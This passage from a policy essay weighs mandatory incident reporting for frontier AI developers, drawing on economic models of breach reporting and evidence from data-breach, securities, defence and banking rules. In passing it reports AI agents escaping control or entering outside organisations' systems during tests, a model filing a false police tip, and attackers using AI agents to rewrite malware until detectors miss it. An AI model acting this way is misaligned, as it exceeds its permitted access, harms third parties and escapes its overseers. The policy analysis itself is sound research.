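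An average gap can also hide large differences on the hardest tasks. The British and American assessment of July 2026 that Woodward and Rogoyski describe also tested models on attacking 41 recently discovered flaws in the software that runs code in web browsers. The most capable closed models managed to run arbitrary code in about 20 of the 41 cases, on average. Kimi K3, the leading open-weight model at the time, did so in none. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, as a thief would, so the results are a better guide to what a stolen model could do than to what ordinary customers can do. In July, then, stealing one of these closed models would have given an attacker an ability to exploit such flaws that no downloadable model offered.

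The gap also depends partly on distillation. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If that's right, the gap is only three months partly because American developers have guarded their models' answers badly, and stopping distillation would lengthen it for everybody who relies on open-weight models. Reporting could help stop distillation, but it can't do anything about the weights that people have already downloaded. Moonshot can't recall those copies, and no one has to tell an authority what they use them for.

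### Capable models below the threshold

A compute threshold can miss a dangerous model at home as well. DeepSeek's V3 is a useful example of the arithmetic, although it is a foreign model and no longer a leading one. Its developer's technical report gives 37 billion parameters in use at a time and 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text. A standard rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token, so training took about

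6 × (3.7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.48 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

V3's training compute was a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. If its developer had been based in California, it could have trained V3 without becoming a frontier developer under SB 53.

Thresholds also become outdated as developers learn to train more efficiently. Suppose a model was trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the number needed to match it falls by a factor of three every year. After one year a new developer could match it with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, right at the American threshold, and after two years with a third of that. The law would then require reports about the original model but not about new models that match it. Distillation shortens the time further, because a developer that trains its model on another model's answers has less to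 work out for itself.

Lawmakers could instead define the frontier by what a model can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for general-purpose systems that perform no more than a year behind the best. Because that standard changes as the best systems improve, legislators wouldn't have to keep revising a number, and it would include a cheaply trained model if it performed well enough. But a rule based on performance alone would give officials no notice of a training run. Lawmakers could use both tests, with computation as the trigger for advance notice and performance for later reports. Small developers would then have to test their models to find out whether the law applied to them.

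### Early warning when the attacker uses another model

Supporters of reporting can reasonably reply that a patch prompted by one developer's report works no matter whose model the attacker uses.

The espionage campaign of 2025 supports this. MITRE, a non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of hacking methods, has added the campaign, so defenders can look up the steps without knowing anything about Claude. Anthropic published its first account of the campaign in November 2025. Ten months later, it wrote that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals, and that free software now reproduced much of it. The first account had in effect described what many other attackers would soon be doing.

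Most of the defences it called for were also ordinary. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the campaigns seen so far relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, and they cite a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Fixing those weaknesses works against attackers whether they use Claude, Kimi or no AI at all.

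Some warnings soon become useless, though. A Russian-speaking espionage group described in Anthropic's September report had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware and, when one did, rewrite the malware until it no longer did. A list of the group's files would have been useless almost as soon as anyone circulated it, but advice about its methods, such as tricking officials into approving a sign-in on the attacker's device, would have stayed useful. Reports meant to help against other models should therefore describe how an attack works, which California's law doesn't require.

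The reply also depends on somebody acting on the warning in time. The 2025 methods spread as forecast, but attackers adopted them while the warning was available to everyone. If open-weight models catch up in three to seven months, a bank that installs patches within weeks can be ready for them, but a hospital that takes a year will face them with the same security holes it had when the report was filed.

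## Will companies look for breaches and report them?

A warning can help other developers only if the first victim notices the attack and reports it. Detecting attacks costs money and reporting them can damage a company's reputation, so a legal duty doesn't guarantee that companies will do either. *The economics of mandatory security breach reporting to authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2016) models when a firm would obey such a duty. The model was meant for ordinary companies, but it explains much of what AI developers have done and shows why an appropriate penalty is hard to set.

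### The firm, the regulator and the audit

This is a principal–agent model, in which a principal wants an agent to do something but can't fully see what the agent does. Here the principal is a regulator, and the agents are two identical firms. Each firm chooses how much to spend on security and whether to report the breaches it notices. The regulator chooses how often to audit. An audit finds every breach, and a firm with an unreported breach pays a fine.

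The model's main variables are:

- *x*, the firm's spending on security;
- *P*, the chance of a breach, which falls as either firm spends more, because attacks spread between them;
- *B*, the direct damage from a breach;
- *R*, the cost of disclosure, meaning paperwork and any business the firm loses if the news gets out;
- *S*, the fine;
- *a*, the chance of an audit;
- *m*, the share of breaches that the firm's own detectors miss.

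The firm's expected cost is then

*x* + *P* × [*B* + (1 − *m*) × *C* + *m* × *a*(*R* + *S*)],

where *C* depends on what the firm does about a breach it has noticed. If it reports, *C* is *R*. If it hides the breach, *C* is *a*(*R* + *S*), because an audit would bring both the fine and the bad publicity. Reporting is therefore worthwhile only if

*a* ≥ *R* ÷ (*R* + *S*).

If disclosure costs anything, no firm reports without audits, however large the fine. If disclosure costs $10 million and the fine is also $10 million, the regulator has to audit half of all firms to get them to report. Laube and Böhme apply the same ratio to Germany, which had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012. A law covering all of them would need more than 40,000 audits.

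In the formula, *a*(*R* + *S*) is the cost of missing a breach as well as the cost of hiding one, because auditors can't tell a firm that kept quiet from a firm that never knew. Once audits are frequent enough in the model to make firms report every breach they notice, the only firms fined are those that didn't know they had been breached. Suppose 100 breaches occur and firms notice 80 of them, the rate that Laube and Böhme took from a test of the best intrusion detectors. With a 50 percent chance of an audit, the firms report all 80. Auditors find ten of the other 20 and fine those firms $10 million each for breaches they never noticed.

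The regulator could raise the fine to $90 million and audit only 10 percent of firms. Auditors would find two of the 20 missed breaches, and the two firms affected would each lose $100 million, including the cost of disclosure. The total loss is still $200 million, but two firms bear it instead of ten. Alternatively, the regulator could excuse any firm that plausibly claims ignorance. That protects honest firms, but dishonest ones can make the same claim, and every firm gains a reason not to look hard for breaches.

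California's SB 53 (text on Counsel Stack) gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it, so a developer that never discovers an incident doesn't have to report it. New York's law is somewhat stricter because its deadline can start when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. A developer with strong signs of a break-in therefore can't wait until it is certain.

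Laube and Böhme conclude that a reporting law with audits benefits society when attacks spread easily between firms, disclosure costs firms little, detectors rarely fail, and the authority turns reports into useful advice. They knew of no empirical evidence that authorities do this well.

### A handful of rich developers

Frontier AI is a much easier case in one respect because it has so few developers. BIS counted at most 15 companies above its thresholds in 2024, so a government could afford to audit every one each year. That advantage does not extend to the size of the fine. The table shows how likely exposure would have to be before a developer would report a covered incident, assuming that disclosure costs it $10 million (an invented figure) and that a euro is worth a dollar.

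| Law | Maximum fine | Chance of exposure needed |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | 91% |
| New York or Illinois, later violation | $3 million | 77% |
| New York's 2025 text, first violation | $10 million | 50% |
| New York's 2025 text, later violation | $30 million | 25% |
| EU, developer with €10 billion turnover | €300 million | 3% |

These figures assume that an audit always uncovers a hidden theft. An auditor who arrives months after a foreign intelligence service has copied the weights and erased the evidence might well find nothing. If audits uncovered three in ten hidden thefts, even a developer audited every year would have only a 30 percent chance of exposure, and the fine would have to exceed $23 million to make reporting worthwhile.

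The model also assumes that disclosure costs the same whether a firm reports the breach itself or an auditor exposes it. That is probably wrong for a large AI developer. Laube and Böhme cite an earlier study in which firms lost an average of 2.1 percent of their market value within two days of a breach becoming public. For a developer worth $500 billion, that would be $10.5 billion. A confidential report avoids this loss unless it leaks, so the developer has to compare the chance that the theft becomes public if it stays quiet with the chance that its report leaks. If it puts the chance of a leak at 5 percent, hiding the theft makes financial sense only if the chance of exposure is below about 5 percent. The agency's ability to keep reports secret therefore matters far more than a $1 million fine, which barely changes the comparison.

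Developers are under close watch. After the Hugging Face break-in, 15 states joined a coalition demanding transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. But that break-in had an outside victim, which noticed the intruder and announced it. When spies copy a developer's weights, the developer is the victim, and nobody else would normally see it happen except the thieves and perhaps an intelligence agency watching them.

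In another way, the model underestimates the value of reporting laws. It counts only firms' costs, including fines, even though that money goes to the state. If terrorists used a stolen AI system, most of the harm would fall on people outside the industry. A government that counted this harm could justify stricter enforcement than the model implies.

### Spending on detection

The first model treats the share of missed breaches as fixed, but firms can buy better detectors. *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, a 2015 companion paper by Laube and Böhme, models two firms that each divide a budget between production, preventing breaches and detecting them. It assumes that the regulator audits every firm, and compares the firms' choices with the split that would maximize their combined profit.

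| | Prevention, share of budget | Detection, share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| No reporting law | 1.3% | 15.1% |
| Reporting law, with a fine of 1% of budget | 15.5% | 0.9% |
| Best for both firms together | 16.5% | 0.2% |

Under the law, firms spend too much on detection and too little on prevention. They buy detectors partly to avoid fines for breaches they would otherwise miss. They underinvest in prevention because some of the benefit goes to the other firm, which learns better methods through the authority. A higher fine worsens the imbalance because it raises spending on detection and leaves prevention unchanged. Still, in this example firms come much closer to the best split with the law than without it.

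There is little reason to trust the precise percentages, because they depend on an assumption that an undetected breach costs a firm half its budget, more than 50 times as much as a detected one. According to the paper, no empirical study supports any particular figure. It is reasonable to assume that undetected breaches cost more in ordinary hacking, since an intruder who stays longer does more damage. But that assumption fits the theft of model weights badly, because once spies have copied the file, they have the model whether or not the developer notices.

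This changes the result. By the paper's formulas, a firm under no reporting law would spend nothing on detection unless missing a breach cost it about 25 times as much as catching it. A developer worried mainly about stolen weights could therefore spend too little on detection, whereas the firms in the paper spend too much. Some of what the paper counts as overspending would also be welcome here, because its ideal split of spending considers only the two firms' interests.

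A 2026 incident at Anthropic suggests that detection is slower than reporting. On July 18, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was trying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, the company discovered this on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7, nine days after that. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Because their website had marked the tip as spam, they had not known about it until Anthropic contacted them, according to Anderson (2026) in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*.

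No AI law required that report, and the incident did little harm. But a 72-hour deadline starting on the day of discovery would have shortened the 81-day delay by only six days.

The same thing happened with the three outside organisations whose systems Anthropic's models had entered during tests. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began searching its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It notified the organisations on July 27, and the two it reached had not noticed anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a wider search, of about 481 million transcripts, brought the number of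 incidents to four.

Anthropic had the evidence in its files for about three months and found it within a day or so of looking. OpenAI's announcement prompted the search, which is good evidence that one developer's disclosure can lead another to discover its own breaches. A confidential report from OpenAI to an agency would have prompted the search only if the agency had passed the news on. These cases were also easy to detect because the models left a written record of what they did, whereas a foreign intelligence service would try not to leave one.

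### Noticing and keeping quiet

OpenAI noticed an intrusion in 2023 and chose not to report it. Early that year a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the *New York Times* article that revealed the incident, says that executives told employees in April 2023 but did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

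The executives saw no threat to national security, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also thought the hacker was acting privately, and knew of no link to another country's government. They may have been right about the hacker, but the FBI is much better placed than a software company to find out whether a hacker works for a foreign state. The FBI never got the chance, partly because the company relied on its own guess. The public learned of the intrusion about 15 months after the staff did, and only because two people spoke anonymously to a newspaper.

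Under the model, OpenAI's silence was predictable because it had detected the breach, expected disclosure to hurt the company, and faced no audit or fine. It would probably not have to report the same intrusion to California today, because the hacker took no weights.

A government can also learn of an incident and still get few details. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company had told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, says OpenAI answered the state's investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, with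 "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and published detailed reports on what happened.

The lawsuit is also a current example of the problem in Laube and Böhme's model. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Ignoring a sign is culpable in a way that missing it may not be, but even a state with subpoena powers did not say which OpenAI had done.

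California is suing under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and the court has not ruled. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The state's demand that OpenAI give up any profits from the conduct could cost the company much more.

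An earlier dispute showed how hard it is to establish a violation of SB 53 itself. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework required extra safeguards against deception and sabotage by such a model, and that OpenAI had apparently released it without them. As Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the company replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had no definitive way to measure such independence and relied on substitute tests.

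Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. The watchdog was able to complain because the disputed document was public. But if a developer privately decides that an incident doesn't meet the legal definition, no outsider will see that decision.

### Making honesty pay

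Whistleblowers have a great advantage over auditors because they may know what the managers knew. An engineer who attended the meeting where executives decided to stay silent can tell officials that the company hid a breach, which an audit in Laube and Böhme's model could never reveal. The threat of exposure also grows quickly with the number of people who know. If each employee who knows about a breach has a hypothetical, independent 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 14 percent with three employees and 64 percent with 20. A company that wants to hide a breach will therefore tell as few people as possible, which makes it harder to repair the damage.

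Real employees seem more reluctant than this. OpenAI told its staff about the 2023 intrusion at a company-wide meeting, but the news took more than a year to come out. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a manager there, wrote to the board after the intrusion that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He said the company had accused him of leaking other information and that the dismissal was politically motivated, while OpenAI said his security concerns had nothing to do with it. The dismissal could have made his colleagues more cautious whichever account was true. California now alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. The attorney general's office has asked anyone with relevant information to contact it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered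 the public* (2026).

Legal protection could make employees more willing to report breaches, but California's is limited. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 cut the number of people protected and weakened the safeguards. An engineer who knows only that someone has copied the weights would also have to decide whether the theft is dangerous enough to qualify for protection before risking their career by reporting it. A simple rule protecting anyone who reports a theft of weights to a named government office would work better.

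Tips can also alert a company to a breach it didn't know about. In April 2026, an outsider alerted Anthropic to a problem at its data-labelling vendors, where a few contractors had obtained an access key and used Anthropic's models for unauthorised work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says the contractors' route to the models had been open for several weeks and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

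Immunity for companies that report promptly would lower the cost of disclosure. If that cost fell from $10 million to $2 million and the fine for not reporting were $10 million, reporting would become worthwhile at a 17 percent chance of exposure instead of 50 percent. When Laube and Böhme wrote in 2015, the US government was considering such protection for firms that shared information about breaches. Immunity from lawsuits would do less for a developer that mainly fears a fall in its share price, because investors could still sell.

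Lowering the cost of disclosure could weaken prevention. Under the companion paper's formulas, if disclosure cost a firm 0.1 percent of its budget instead of 1.1 percent, with the fine unchanged, the firm would raise its spending on detection from 0.9 to 12.8 percent of its budget and cut prevention from 15.5 to 3.1 percent. The size of the change depends on the paper's guesses, but the direction makes sense because a firm that loses little by admitting a breach has less reason to prevent one. To limit this effect, lawmakers could, for example, bar the state from using a prompt report as evidence against the developer, but leave the developer liable if other evidence showed that it had neglected basic security.

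Penalties for false statements avoid the unfairness in the model because they fall only on companies that lie, so they could be very large without threatening a firm that honestly missed a breach. SB 53 already forbids developers from lying about catastrophic risks, how they manage those risks or whether they follow their own frameworks, as AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains. But such penalties don't apply to a company that says nothing, and the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex shows that a vague statement can also protect a company.

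Officials could address this by asking about the search as well as the result. A periodic report could require a developer to state when it last checked its records for unusual copying of model weights, which systems the check covered and what it found. It is much easier for an auditor to establish whether a search took place than whether an executive knew about a theft. A developer that hadn't looked would have to admit it or tell a lie that an auditor could expose. Anthropic's experience in July suggests that simply being asked might lead developers to find incidents, at least those that left traces.

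Lawmakers would have to keep the questions narrow. A developer that fears prosecution for leaving something out may report every oddity in its logs, as banks do with suspicious payments, and make the important one hard to find.

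## Has mandatory reporting improved security in other fields?

Companies other than banks also have legal duties to report security problems, and these duties differ in ways that matter for AI. In the United States, companies must tell customers when someone obtains their personal data, listed companies must tell investors about serious cyberattacks, and defence contractors must tell the Department of Defense about intrusions.

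| Duty | Who receives the report | Typical attacker | Standards or inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| State breach notification laws | Customers, and in many states a regulator | Criminals | Usually none attached to the duty |
| Stock market disclosure | The public | Criminals, some foreign states | None attached to the duty |
| Defence contractors' incident reports | The Department of Defense, in confidence | Foreign states and criminals | A detailed standard, long with little checking |
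| Banks' suspicious activity reports | A government financial crime unit, in confidence | Money launderers and fraudsters | Detailed rules and regular examinations |

The best evidence comes from breach notification laws. All 50 states passed one between 2003 and 2018, but at different times, so economists can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one.

### Breach notification and identity theft

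Legislators hoped these laws would warn customers so that they could protect themselves, for example by blocking new loans in their name. They also hoped companies would improve their security to avoid the embarrassment of sending these warnings.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, found that state disclosure laws reduced identity theft by 6.1 percent on average. Using victims' reports to the US Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, they compared the change in each state after it adopted a law with the change over the same period in states without one, and allowed for differences in income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud. States with more identity theft did not adopt the laws sooner, so the comparison is less likely to be misleading.

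The estimate is not very precise. A draft by Romanosky and colleagues put the reduction at 5.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.7 to 9.8 percent. An earlier version, with data only up to 2007, found a reduction of 2 percent, as the security expert Bruce Schneier noted in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. Stricter laws did no better than lenient ones.

It is also unclear what the laws changed. Romanosky and colleagues describe the result as a fall in identity theft caused by breaches, but their data cover all identity theft, including cases that began with a stolen wallet. They attribute up to 35 percent of known cases to company breaches. If the laws affected only those cases, identity theft from breaches must have fallen by about 17 percent for the total to fall by 6.1 percent. That is a large drop given how little customers did with the warnings. After a breach at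 the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10 percent of the 163,000 people affected accepted free credit monitoring. Either companies improved their security a great deal, or something else reduced identity theft in the same states.

Kesari (2023), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, used data up to 2020 to test which provisions of these laws affected identity theft. Kesari compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of states that had not, chosen so that their identity theft had followed a similar path before the adoption.

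| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify customers | −5.6% |
| Customers may sue | −3.4% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed deadline for notice | −9.3% |
| Notice to a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Duty covers encrypted data stolen with its key | −11.5% |
| No exemption for low-risk breaches | +4.9% |

The figure for notice to a regulator is the most relevant to AI because it suggests that reporting to an authority can achieve something that notifying customers does not. Kesari's explanation is that regulators have more expertise and resources than the average consumer, though the method can't show how the reduction came about. Companies in these states also had to notify their customers, so the figure doesn't show what a confidential report would do alone.

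The evidence on the other provisions is less reliable. Like Kesari, Sullivan and Maniff (2016, for the Kansas City Fed) linked notice to regulators with less identity theft. But according to Kesari, the two studies reached opposite results on deadlines, encryption and the low-risk exemption. Both used reasonable methods, so a legislator shouldn't copy those three provisions on the basis of either study.

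Kesari's explanation for the low-risk exemption is that a company seeking it usually has to investigate the breach and show that the breach is unlikely to hurt anyone. The investigation, or the systems needed to carry it out, may improve the company's security more than sending customers another letter would.

### Did companies become more secure?

Fewer identity thefts could mean that customers protected themselves better while companies were as easy to break into as before. For AI, how hard companies are to break into matters more, because a developer whose model weights have been stolen has no equivalent of a credit freeze to limit the damage.

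Vaaler and Greenwood's *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) counted breaches directly, using a public database for 2005 to 2019. Breach notification laws reduced neither the number of breaches nor the number of records exposed. Identity theft fell in the years up to 2010, which agrees with the 2011 study, but did not change significantly over the whole period.

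Breach counts are hard to interpret because the laws also make companies disclose more breaches. Nieuwesteeg (2014) found in *The legal position and societal effects of security breach notification laws* that American laws increased the number of notifications by at least 50 percent. If a law raised the share of breaches that become known by half, it could prevent a third of all breaches without changing the number of known breaches. Vaaler and Greenwood's result is therefore weaker evidence against the laws than it appears.

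Kim, Wang and Wu (2024) followed individual firms in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* and reached the opposite conclusion. Firms had significantly fewer breaches after the laws took effect, especially those that relied heavily on sensitive customer data. They were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls. More disclosure would normally raise the number of recorded breaches, so it can't easily explain the fall. But a firm that hid its breaches would look the same in the data as one that had prevented them.

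In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment*, Murciano-Goroff (2019) measured what firms did to protect themselves, using archived copies of websites to see which version of web server software 213,810 firms were running. Firms with older software were more likely to suffer a breach. After California passed the first notification law in 2002, firms based there ran software that was 1.8 to 2.8 percent newer than it would otherwise have been. In one estimate, the difference was about ten days, on software that was typically more than a year and a half old.

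This probably understates the effect somewhat, because the law also covered firms outside California with Californian customers, and some of those firms served as the comparison group. Web server software is also only one part of a company's defences, but it is the closest this research comes to measuring security directly. Murciano-Goroff calls the effect modest.

Firms respond more clearly when a law rewards a specific measure. A 2011 study by Miller and Tucker, cited by Murciano-Goroff, found more encryption in states that excused companies from reporting the loss of encrypted data. An AI law could excuse a developer from reporting the theft of encrypted weights, as long as the thief had not also taken the key. Kesari's encryption result shows why that condition might matter.

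### Do customers punish careless companies?

The argument for public notification depends on companies losing business when they admit a breach. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested this at Home Depot, an American hardware chain from which criminals stole 56 million card numbers in 2014. Angry customers could easily switch if the rival chain Lowe's had a store nearby, so the study compared 188 Home Depot stores that had a Lowe's within three miles with 114 that did not, over 20 weeks around the disclosure. It found no sign that the stores near a Lowe's lost sales.

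The study is less conclusive than its title suggests. Its published margins of error don't rule out a drop in sales of as much as about 16 percent at stores near a Lowe's, relative to the others. The count of visits is more precise, and makes a drop of more than about 5 percent unlikely. The data also covered only debit card purchases through one bank. Another study that Hydari and colleagues cite found that customers of a breached retailer spent less through the affected sales channel, though many moved to the retailer's other channel and the effect faded.

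Investors also seem to forget breaches quickly. Romanosky and colleagues cite research in which share prices fell by 0.6 percent on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach and then recovered. That is much less than the 2.1 percent that Laube and Böhme cited, but a 0.6 percent fall would still take $3 billion off the value of a developer worth $500 billion, which is more than enough to tempt it not to disclose a breach.

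This helps explain why public disclosure seems too weak to make companies much more secure, yet companies fear it enough to avoid it. Nieuwesteeg found that fewer than 0.05 percent of American companies in his data notified anyone of a breach over eight years, whereas 88 percent of companies in a British survey said they had experienced data theft in 2009 alone. The two figures measure different things and the American data were incomplete, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain easily. Concern about reputation was a major reason companies didn't comply.

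### What listed companies tell investors

In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, adopted a rule on public disclosure of cyberattacks. A listed company must file a notice within four business days of deciding that an attack is "material", which roughly means a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must also describe each year how it manages cyber risk. The attorney general can delay a notice that would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

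The rule soon produced reports about a foreign intelligence service. In January 2024 Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise each disclosed that Russian state hackers had got into employees' email. Microsoft had discovered the intrusion a week earlier and explained that the hackers had guessed the password of an old test account, so other companies could check for the same weakness. Hewlett Packard Enterprise had learned in December 2023 of hackers who had first got in that May. As with the Google engineer, a reporting deadline of a few days did not shorten the months before anyone noticed the intrusion.

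Neither company had concluded that its attack was material. In May 2024 an SEC official asked companies to report such attacks in a different section of the form, so that investors could tell which attacks were material. Companies can end up reporting less important events even when a rule covers only important ones, because they would rather report too much than be accused of hiding something.

No study appears to isolate the rule's effect on how well companies defend themselves. Counting filings wouldn't measure that effect, for the same reason that breach counts are unreliable. Research on earlier disclosures gives little reason to expect a large effect. Kesari cites one study that found share prices recovered soon after an announcement and another that found signs of insider trading before the public knew.

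The rule may still fill part of the gap in state AI laws. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is listed in the United States. If spies copied the weights of its best model and Alphabet judged the theft material, it would have to tell the public within four business days, even though California would not require a report. But a large company could reasonably argue that the theft of one model would not affect its profits enough to matter to investors. Danger to the public would count only if it also threatened the company.

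### Defence contractors

Of these companies, defence contractors face the attackers most like those that worry AI developers, and they have the most similar reporting duty. A contractor that discovers a cyber incident affecting protected military information must report it to the Department of Defense within 72 hours. It must also keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days and hand over any malicious software it finds. The department can study the attack and warn other contractors. The contract clause that imposes these duties also makes the company meet a security standard with 110 requirements.

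These rules did not stop foreign states from stealing military secrets. In early 2018, hackers working for the Chinese government took 614 gigabytes of data from a US Navy contractor, including plans for a new submarine-launched missile, according to the *Washington Post*. One theft doesn't prove that the duty was useless, since contractors might have lost more without it. The department may be the only organisation with the information to estimate how many thefts its warnings prevented, but it has not published an estimate.

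In 2019 the department's inspector general reported that contractors did not consistently follow the security measures the standard required. Some had not enforced strong passwords or properly set up multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Some did not properly document and track security incidents, which would make it hard to report them. The department had not checked whether contractors met the standard before giving them sensitive information.

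The case of MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, shows the risk of letting companies assess their own security. In 2021 it reported a security score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. The next year an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. According to the US Department of Justice, MORSECORP corrected the figure only in 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. It later settled for $4.6 million.

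A government that received only the first score would have considered the company one of its safest suppliers. An AI developer's description of how it protects its weights could mislead a government in the same way. The contractor had to give a number, which an outsider could check against a published standard, but it would be much harder to show that a developer had lied by calling its defences "robust".

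### Banks that cry wolf

Banks report too much, unlike the companies that hide breaches. They must report transactions they suspect involve crime, and they may not tell the customer. The government can fine a bank heavily for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be criminal, but a bank faces little penalty for filing a useless report. American financial companies filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year.

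*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models how fines for failing to report suspicious transactions affect what banks report. In the model, a bank examines each transaction and learns roughly how suspicious it is. The bank then decides whether to report it, but can't reliably convey how suspicious it is. The government uses the reports to choose what to investigate. Raising the fine at first makes the bank report more of the transactions that deserve attention. Beyond a certain point, the bank also reports ordinary transactions, and the government can no longer find the important ones.

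A simplified example with invented figures shows how badly this can go. A bank has 100 very suspicious transactions, each with a 20 percent chance of being criminal, and 9,900 slightly odd ones, each with a 0.1 percent chance. Filing a report costs $50, and the government can investigate 50 reports. The bank always pays the fine for a criminal transaction it fails to report.

| | Fine of $10,000 | Fine of $100,000 |
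|---|---|---|
| Expected fine for not reporting a very suspicious transaction | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected fine for not reporting a slightly odd one | $10 | $100 |
| Reports filed | 100 | 10,000 |
| Criminal transactions the government finds | 10 | Fewer than 1 |

With the higher fine, the bank saves money by reporting everything. The government then receives reports on about 30 criminal transactions instead of 20, but it chooses 50 reports almost at random and will probably find none of them. The bank also has less reason to examine its transactions carefully, since it will report them anyway.

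Takáts found that American evidence was consistent with the model. He suggested lowering fines and charging a fee for each report, so that banks would file only when they had a real suspicion. A fee would suit AI incidents poorly, because one missed report could matter far more than a hundred unnecessary ones. Narrowly defining which incidents must be reported would also discourage unnecessary reports.

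Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2017 that European authorities investigated only about 10 percent of these reports further, a share that had not changed since 2006. In the United States, however, the Government Accountability Office estimated in 2020 that 72 percent of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used banks' reports in their investigations between 2015 and 2018. Both findings can be true, because most individual reports may prompt no further investigation while the collection as a whole still helps an investigator who already has a suspect and wants to know where the money went.

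Reports of distillation could go into a database, as bank reports do, because they are most useful when officials compare them. But someone has to read a warning about stolen weights and act on it at once. If both arrive in the same inbox, officials could miss a report of theft among the many about distillation.

The crying wolf problem also limits how far lawmakers should raise fines. California's maximum of $1 million is probably too low, but a fine of hundreds of millions of dollars for breaking a vague duty to report anything that might be dangerous could lead even 15 developers to flood the government with reports. A large fine is much safer if it applies only to clearly defined events, such as someone copying the weights of a frontier model, because a developer can't protect itself by reporting thousands of events that don't fit the definition.

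### What carries over to frontier AI

No published study appears to measure whether mandatory reporting reduces theft by foreign states, in AI or any other industry. The breach notification studies mostly measure ordinary crime. The defence contractors' reports do cover attacks by foreign states, but nobody has publicly compared these contractors with similar companies that did not have to report.

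Researchers will not be able to do such a study for AI soon either. Romanosky and colleagues could look for a change of a few percent in nearly 240,000 reports of identity theft a year. If a foreign state would otherwise steal a frontier model once every two years, a reporting duty that prevented 6 percent of those thefts would prevent about one every 33 years, too few to distinguish from luck. Researchers would instead have to study the defences themselves, as Murciano-Goroff did with web servers, or the speed of warnings.

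The effect on identity theft is a poor guide to what reporting would do for AI security. It depends partly on customers acting once they know about a breach, and a confidential report to a government doesn't reach them. It also depends on the attacker. An identity thief usually wants any large collection of personal data and can move on to an easier company. A foreign intelligence service that wants the best model has only a few developers to choose from and can spend months on each. Software that is ten days newer might stop the thief, but it would rarely stop an intelligence service with a budget of millions.

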